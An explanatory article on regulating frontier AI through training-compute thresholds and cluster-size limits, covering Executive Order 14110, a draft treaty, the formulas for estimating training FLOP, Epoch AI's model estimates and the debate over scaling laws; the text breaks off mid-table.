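# Compute thresholds and limits on cluster size as a way to regulate frontier AI

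## What compute thresholds and cluster limits are

Compute thresholds and cluster limits regulate artificial intelligence by the amount of computing behind it. A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used to make one AI model, above which rules apply. A cluster limit restricts how many specialised chips someone may link together. Both target the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Both rely on the fact that chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and that very few companies can make, while data, code and finished models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains this at length. The United States briefly had rules of both kinds under an executive order of October 2023.

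### Training, inference and clusters

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them. During training, software feeds the model data, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text, images or other material. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or write a program, without changing its parameters. One training run takes vastly more computation than one answer, but popular models give a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in early 2024 that inference already used most AI computing.

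The same chips, called accelerators, do both jobs. They are processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI very fast. Their computing power is usually measured against one Nvidia H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second, so any other chip counts as a multiple or fraction of an H100.

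Even at top speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one with 26 zeros), the threshold the American order set for models. So developers link thousands of accelerators into a cluster, a set of chips that works as one system. The chips don't have to be in one place, and Sastry and colleagues define the word to include scattered clusters. In practice, developers put the chips together because training requires them to exchange data constantly. Each chip works on a share of the data or holds a slice of the model, and after every small step the chips must pool their results before any of them can begin the next, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle.

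A few chips can run inference for one user without exchanging data with the rest. Scher and colleagues note that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much higher bandwidth. Even so, Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) reports that developers both trained and ran large models almost only in data centres, on hundreds to thousands of linked accelerators. Two years later, Scher and colleagues wrote about sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

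### Total operations and speed

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. The speed of a chip or cluster is the number of operations it can perform each second, measured in FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

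People often confuse the total computation used in a training run with the speed of the hardware, partly because "compute" can mean either, as Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) follow a common convention and write FLOP for the total and FLOPS for the speed, so the two terms differ by only one letter.

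Some research needs a large cluster but little total compute. Barnett catalogued 36 technical advances behind two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each advance. One of them, ZeRO, is a method for spreading a training job over many chips. Its inventors used a negligible number of operations, since they could test the method without training a whole model, but their hardware ran at about 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, equivalent to about fifty H100s. A strict limit on hardware would have restricted this work, even though a compute threshold for training runs would not.

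A rule based on total training compute has to specify how operations in different number formats compare, because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A bigger choice is which stages of training to include. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with further rounds of training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favoured counting only pre-training, partly because refinement usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. Apart from a small robotics model, the most it added in any case they knew of was 14 per cent. A year later, Barnett warned that the imbalance might not last, because developers were spending more and more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If that continues, a rule that counts only pre-training will leave out a growing share of the compute.

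### What a line measures and what it does

These rules differ in what they measure and in what happens above the limit. A training-compute threshold measures the total operations used to train a model, whereas a cluster limit measures the size of a set of chips, regardless of how the owner uses them. Above a reporting threshold, a developer must disclose, test or document something, and may then go ahead. Activity above a cap is illegal, either outright or unless it is supervised. The executive order has examples of duties, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has examples of bans.

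| | Line that starts duties | Line that forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Line on the training run (total, in FLOP) | Executive Order 14110: report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Scher and colleagues: no training run above 10^24 FLOP |
| Line on the hardware (speed, in FLOP/s) | Executive Order 14110: report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Scher and colleagues: no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities |

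One regime can combine several cells of the table. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes an international agency that would apply safety standards above one amount of computation and enforce a hard limit at a higher one. Other ideas fit the table badly. Barnett considers giving each researcher or company a budget of, say, 10^21 FLOP a month. This budget counts total operations, but because it is monthly, it also limits average speed, in this case to that of a single H100 running continuously at about 40 per cent of its top rate.

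The ban in the table applies at a compute threshold a hundred times lower than the order's reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend instead that, other things equal, stricter requirements have higher thresholds. They regard training compute as a crude proxy for danger, good for identifying models that deserve a closer look but bad for deciding what should then happen to them. Scher and colleagues also call compute a proxy, and would rather regulate by capability if anyone could predict it before training. But they argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system and that a threshold set too high could be disastrous, so they set theirs low.

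### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set both thresholds and directed the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order's figures applied only until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, which it was to keep up to date.

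The threshold for models was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers that crossed it, or planned to, had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training activities and how they protected them against intruders. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are organised attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

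Some summaries overstate what the order required. Heim and Koessler's introduction lists red-team testing and securing the weights among its requirements. The text of section 4.2 in the Federal Register is narrower. It called for a description of the protective measures a company had taken and, until official testing guidance existed, the results of any relevant red-team testing "that the company has conducted".

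The order's hardware rule applied to clusters that met all three of its conditions. The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter". They had to be "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, so if A connected to B and B to C, A and C belonged to the same set. The cluster also had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, roughly 100,000 H100s. The reporting duty was broader than the one for models because it covered individuals and organisations of every kind as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

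Neither threshold prohibited anything. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations, or build a cluster ten times the listed size, and these clauses required it only to give the government information. A cluster exactly at the hardware threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps half the theoretical speed or less, so the hardware threshold covered clusters that could cross the model threshold within about a month.

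At first, hardly any companies exceeded either threshold. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly notices (Federal Register, 2024) and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

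### Where the definitions strain

Suppose a company fills a data centre with 150,000 linked H100s and uses them only to answer its customers' questions. The model threshold is irrelevant because the company trains nothing there, but the cluster threshold still applies because it depends on what the machines could do. Heim and Koessler read it as covering "the mere possession" of hardware that can serve for training or for running models. That breadth is defensible because the owner could switch the data centre to training, and the rule requires little more than some paperwork. A ban with the same breadth would shut down the company's service, which is why Scher and colleagues would let such clusters continue serving users under monitoring. The order also let an owner fall outside its definition by using links of 100 gigabits per second or less, which would make the cluster worse for training.

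A cluster of 1,000 H100s, about 1 per cent of the order's cluster threshold, would reach 10^26 operations in a little under six and a half years at half its top speed. The order would have required the cluster's owner to report the model, starting from the plan to train it, but not the cluster. The clause on foreign customers directed Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report large training runs by foreigners. Its interim test combined the two thresholds, covering only runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the hardware definition. A foreign customer training a model slowly on a small cluster would have stayed outside the test, even if the run passed 10^26 operations.

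At that scale the gap hardly matters. Barnett cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that pace holds, the methods chosen at the start of a six-year run will be some 700 times less efficient than those available at the end, so the developer would do better to start later. Long runs are a more practical way around the limit at smaller scales. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest set their treaty leaves unmonitored, would take two years to reach the treaty's cap on training compute, which they call somewhat impractical. A cluster limit slows training, but it limits total compute only to the extent that developers are unwilling to wait.

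Two buildings joined by fast fibre make the hardest case. Say each holds 60,000 H100s, so that together they exceed the order's 10^20 operations per second and separately they don't. The order defined more than thirty terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", but "datacenter" wasn't among them, and whether two halls on one campus count as a single one is anybody's guess. Two sites on opposite sides of a city would have escaped however good the cable between them. Commerce evidently saw the difficulty. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register dropped the words about co-location and raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, so that two buildings with a faster connection than that would form one cluster. (It kept the phrase "data center networking", over which a lawyer could still argue that a cable between two sites is something else.)

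The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts chips together if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the links between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they are networked to work on the same job. An owner would have to avoid all three conditions to escape the treaty's definition, whereas the order required every condition to be met, so failing one was enough. Chips that are kept apart, exchange little data and share no job are of little use for training one large model.

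## How a number of chips translates into training compute

Thresholds for models count total operations, but an inspector in a data centre counts chips. Analysts convert between them with two standard formulas, one based on the hardware and one on the model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute with a public database of more than 3,700 AI models.) The hardware formula is:

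C = n × s × u × t

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, t is the length of the run in seconds, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

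Developers sometimes combine the number of chips and the training time into a single figure. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 by the 86,400 seconds in a day, a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI also had to guess the number format, because the chip's peak speed depends on it.

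The model formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training, counting repeats. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P counts only the active parameters.

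The factor of 6 is an approximation, and it is inaccurate for some small models. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which turn tokens into numbers and need almost no arithmetic. These tables hold a tiny share of a frontier model's parameters.

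### A check on DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about one of its models to try both formulas. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The model formula gives:

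6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

In the hardware formula, 2.664 million chip-hours is 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has slower links between chips but the same peak speed for AI arithmetic, which is 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The only unknown left is utilisation, which must have been about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, for the two formulas to agree.

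The 16-bit figure is within Epoch AI's usual range and the 8-bit figure is far below it. Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek trained in mixed precision, with some of the arithmetic in 8-bit and some in longer formats. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would get 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak, about 15 per cent above the estimate from the model formula. With the 8-bit peak, the analyst would get 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the formula's estimate. So the published figures are consistent with each other, but someone with only the hardware details could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

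### From thresholds to chips

The smallest limit in the previous section was the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, their combined speed is:

16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing 10^22 FLOP by that speed gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years, as Scher and colleagues calculated.

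These assumptions are optimistic about chip performance. DeepSeek's chips each sustained about 343 trillion FLOP/s, roughly a third of the speed assumed here. At that rate, sixteen chips would need three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A small cluster might be faster per chip, since sixteen chips fit in two servers and lose less time exchanging data than DeepSeek's 2,048 did.

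At the other end of the scale is the cluster that Executive Order 14110 required owners to report, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) = about 101,000 H100s

A cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold in Executive Order 14110, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation, so it reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The order didn't specify a number format for the peak, so about 50,500 H100s would have been enough to meet the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic.

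The number of chips a training run needs is its total compute divided by the compute one chip can perform in the time available. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 29,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 146,000 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so even the largest of these clusters, at 146,000, is less than 1 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that one data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole site worked on one training run under the same assumptions, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over four days and 5 × 10^26 in three weeks.

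### What moves the answer

The terms of the hardware formula multiply together, so doubling any one of them halves the number of chips needed. The table starts from the 29,000 H100s above and changes one assumption at a time.

| Run of 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 29,000 | |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 14,600 | half |
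| 30% utilisation | 39,000 | 1.3 times as many |
| 50% utilisation | 23,400 | 1.25 times fewer |
| 30 days | 97,500 | 3.3 times as many |
| Nine months | 10,700 | 2.7 times fewer |
| A100s (the generation before the H100) | 92,700 | 3.2 times as many |
| Google TPUs shipped in late 2026 | 11,700 | 2.5 times fewer |

The figure for 8-bit arithmetic is a best case. Halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's peak speed, but DeepSeek's low share of the 8-bit peak suggests that a developer gets only part of the gain. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, but this applies only to sparse arithmetic, where the chip can skip numbers that are zero. Training generally can't use this shortcut, so Clark halves the figure in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and complains that the datasheet doesn't explain this.

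Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also estimated the cost of reaching the thresholds. For H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, he calculated that 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million at $2 each. For A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point format, he assumed 60 per cent utilisation and 80 cents per chip-hour, and got $119 million.

Developers can change run length more freely than the other assumptions in the table, up to a point. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute between 2018 and 2025 to longer runs. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expected frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. After that, further growth would have to come from more chips or faster ones.

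A limit on the number of chips loosens as chips get faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. The number of chips had risen by about 65 per cent since the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 20 per cent faster in three months. At that pace, the same number of chips would provide about 20 per cent more computing power each quarter.

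Together, these effects make the number of chips needed vary widely. A developer using 16-bit arithmetic at 30 per cent utilisation needs 39,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, 50 per cent utilisation and nine months, the developer needs about 4,300 H100s or about 1,700 of the newer TPUs. The last two figures assume that 8-bit arithmetic delivers its full gain, so they are closer to a lower bound than a forecast.

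### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Because chips differ so much, most proposals limit computing power and not the number of chips. One example is the draft treaty published alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Besides the H100's 16-bit speed, which it rounds to 990 trillion FLOP/s, *Article II* of the treaty defines the H100-equivalent by a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. American export controls use TPP too. The formula is:

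TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, without the sparsity shortcut. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step is a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it performs 990 trillion, which gives the same score, since 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers therefore gets no higher score.

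Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,440. Their combined speed is 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, which coincidentally has the same digits as the TPP of a single H100. The speed is multiplied by 16 because there are 16 chips, while TPP multiplies one chip's speed by the bit length of the operation, which is also 16.

The treaty counts the operations in a training run as either the actual number or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation, although it is half the work of a 16-bit one, and a 32-bit operation counts as two. Using 8-bit arithmetic lets a developer reach the cap sooner but doesn't allow more operations beneath it. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, so a 32-bit run would have a lower total in its database than under the treaty.

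Both units measure only arithmetic and leave out memory and communication between chips. The H800 therefore counts as one H100-equivalent despite its slower links, which matter a great deal in a large cluster. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s, according to its *Our latest work*. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. A limit in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth, though the growth was in capacity for running models, not training them.

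### Estimates for well-known models

Few developers of leading models now publish the numbers that either formula needs. The *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. Most figures are therefore estimates by outsiders, chiefly Epoch AI. The table below draws on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, and on a later summary for Grok 4. The last column converts each figure into H100s under the same assumptions as before (16-bit, 40 per cent utilisation, 100 days) and does not show the hardware that the developer used.

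| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's label | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | Low precision | 6,100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company's remarks about cost | Low precision | 9,900 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High precision | 11,100 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision | 11,100 |
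| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware | Low precision | 14,600 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with similar models | Speculative | 44,000 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements | High precision | 135,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | Not given in the summary | Not given | 146,000 |

Epoch AI prefers to calculate training compute from the numbers of parameters and tokens, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. If it can't use either method, it can estimate compute from the cost of a run. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that developers sometimes reveal only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of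 data points. These descriptions fit a wide range of compute totals.

When there are no such clues, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests (benchmarks). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To limit the distortion from better training methods, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

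Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more compute at inference. It also warns researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how compute affects performance, because the estimates are themselves based on performance.

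Epoch AI itself reports large uncertainty in its estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, the current labels mean that Epoch AI is 90 per cent sure a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The page's example of a confident estimate is a hypothetical company disclosing that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. At the usual range of utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that run would use between 3.5 × 10^25 and 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

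Errors of this size matter most near a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two public models had passed 10^26 FLOP by April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, released the next month, took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so outsiders can't tell from this estimate whether it also passed 10^26. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but couldn't rule out.

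Grok 4, released in 2025, was still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, but larger runs have probably taken place. According to the summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the New Carlisle site alone could perform nearly five times Grok 4's total in 100 days. Larger runs are probably missing from the summary because developers have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate their compute.

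### What the totals leave out

The model formula suits pre-training, where the text already exists and the model learns from all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own practice answers, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If it generates four answers of equal length for every one it learns from, generation takes eight operations per parameter for each token it learns from and learning takes six, so counting only the learning would miss more than half the compute. The definition of a training run in *Article II* includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether generating the answers counts.

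Published compute totals are inconsistent about whether they include fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model. According to Epoch AI's documentation, fine-tuning is recorded in a separate column, but according to the description that Our World in Data reproduces, the total includes it. Including it makes little difference for DeepSeek-V3, because all training after pre-training and an extension to longer texts took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2 per cent.

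Those 5,000 hours, however, leave out some of the compute used to produce the model. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case a model from its R1 series. The published total covers V3's own training but not the compute that went into the R1-series model. The R1 that DeepSeek released was also built on V3, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as a single model. A rule that counted them separately would have to specify which model's total includes the shared computation. The same problem arises whenever a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, and such synthetic data can take a great deal of inference to produce.

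Compute figures for a final training run also leave out failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek says that its figures exclude earlier research and tests of different designs. Clark multiplied his costs by 1.5, which raised the price of 10^26 FLOP from $69 million to $104 million, but this allows only for bugs and breakdowns in the main run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent on compute for research and development. An inspector who multiplied a company's chips by the days in a year would therefore greatly overestimate the compute used to train its largest model.

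## The argument that chip counts decide who can build the strongest models

The hardware formula converts a number of chips into an amount of training compute. Limits on chips can shape AI development only if that compute in turn makes a difference to what models can do. The usual argument for such limits runs as follows:

1. Models become more capable as developers use more compute to train them.
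2. The strongest models need many chips working together.
3. Governments can see, count and withhold these chips, and few companies supply them.
4. So whoever controls access to large clusters shapes who can train the strongest models.

This argument is about who can build strong models, while most of the academic dispute over compute thresholds is about whether a model trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is dangerous. A critic can deny any reliable link between compute and danger and still accept every step above. The relationship between compute and capability can also change over time without undermining the argument, as long as a developer can, at any given time, build a better model with more compute than with less.

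### Scaling laws

During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text over and over, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

In the formula L = aC^(-b), L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results for one kind of model. If b is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Each further reduction of that size therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Developers have been willing to make such increases. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Later research changed the shape of these curves, called scaling laws, but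 still found strong returns to scale.

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, though they accept that every link is imperfect. Bigger models did worse on some tasks, although for some of those tasks the usual pattern returned at larger scale. Other abilities seemed to appear suddenly, partly because tests gave no credit for almost correct answers, but such answers are often useless in practice. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post drawing on experience of training models, accepts the general rule but warns that applying it is harder than people now assume.

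### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on regulators being able to learn a model's training compute early. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, and a cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing either. It is also hard to get under a threshold by using less compute, because the same methods then produce a worse model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and universities.

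Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests and full risk assessments measure risk better than compute does. But these are expensive, and nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Heim and Koessler therefore propose compute as the first check, and compare it to the user count in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

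Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time she led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Her evidence includes a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

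These comparisons use parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. Falcon 180B's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the model formula, that is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. It still performed better, which supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

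She attributes such results to better data, training methods and architectures. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress and that, with any given set of methods, less compute still means a weaker model. Their reply is enough to defend the argument about who can build the strongest models, since a developer with a large cluster can usually adopt the better methods too. It is less help to a regulator with a fixed threshold, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires.

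Hooker's objection about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast loss well, but policymakers want to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack, for example. Researchers often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models, and a legal threshold may require extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude. She grants that code generation has scaled quite predictably over ten orders of magnitude, but she says nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. Heim and Koessler also acknowledge great uncertainty about the right level, and they propose attaching modest duties to the threshold so that a mistake does little harm.

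Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimate that techniques applied after pre-training, such as tool use or step-by-step reasoning, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Hooker cites this estimate as evidence against thresholds, which don't count such gains. Heim and Koessler cite it too, but think the gains are too small to let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training, especially since some of the techniques work better on large models. They suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for future techniques, though that wouldn't be enough if those techniques added another factor of 20.

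*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that developers could use more inference to make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it. The gain has limits, since a developer who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well. A threshold on training compute would not catch this use of inference, but a limit on cluster size would restrict it, because inference on that scale takes a lot of chips.

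*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation to the list of ways to stay under a threshold. A small model that learns from a strong one can reach comparable capability with much less compute. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep certain actors from getting strong models. It is less of a problem for the claim that chip counts decide who can build the strongest models, because someone has to train the strong model first.

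Hooker's criticism is strongest on the link from capability to risk. Two models can have identical training compute while only one has had safety training. The American order's lower threshold for biological models has the same weakness, since one model exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in danger. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools, which generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on data quality. They also think most AI rules, including those on discrimination and copyright, should apply regardless of compute.

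Compute remains a reasonable way to choose which general-purpose models to examine, and the premise that more compute makes these models more capable still holds. Hooker's critique refutes a separate idea, that some fixed number of operations separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### How many chips the leaders use

The need for many chips comes from the need to finish within months, while the model is still worth having.

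*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 systems, each on a single campus and capable of training large models. Among the leading systems in January 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had the most chips, with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had the most, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households.

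The speed of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year because developers bought 1.6 times as many chips each year and the chips improved by the same factor. Changes in the kind of processor can matter even more. Hooker recalls that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to teach a system to recognise cats in images. A year later, another team did the same with two such cores and four GPUs.

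Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They doubt that one site could get that much power and expect companies to spread training runs over several locations. Spreading out the runs depends on low-communication training working well enough, and it would make the chips harder to find, but developers would still need them.

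Frontier developers also use far more chips than a single training run requires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
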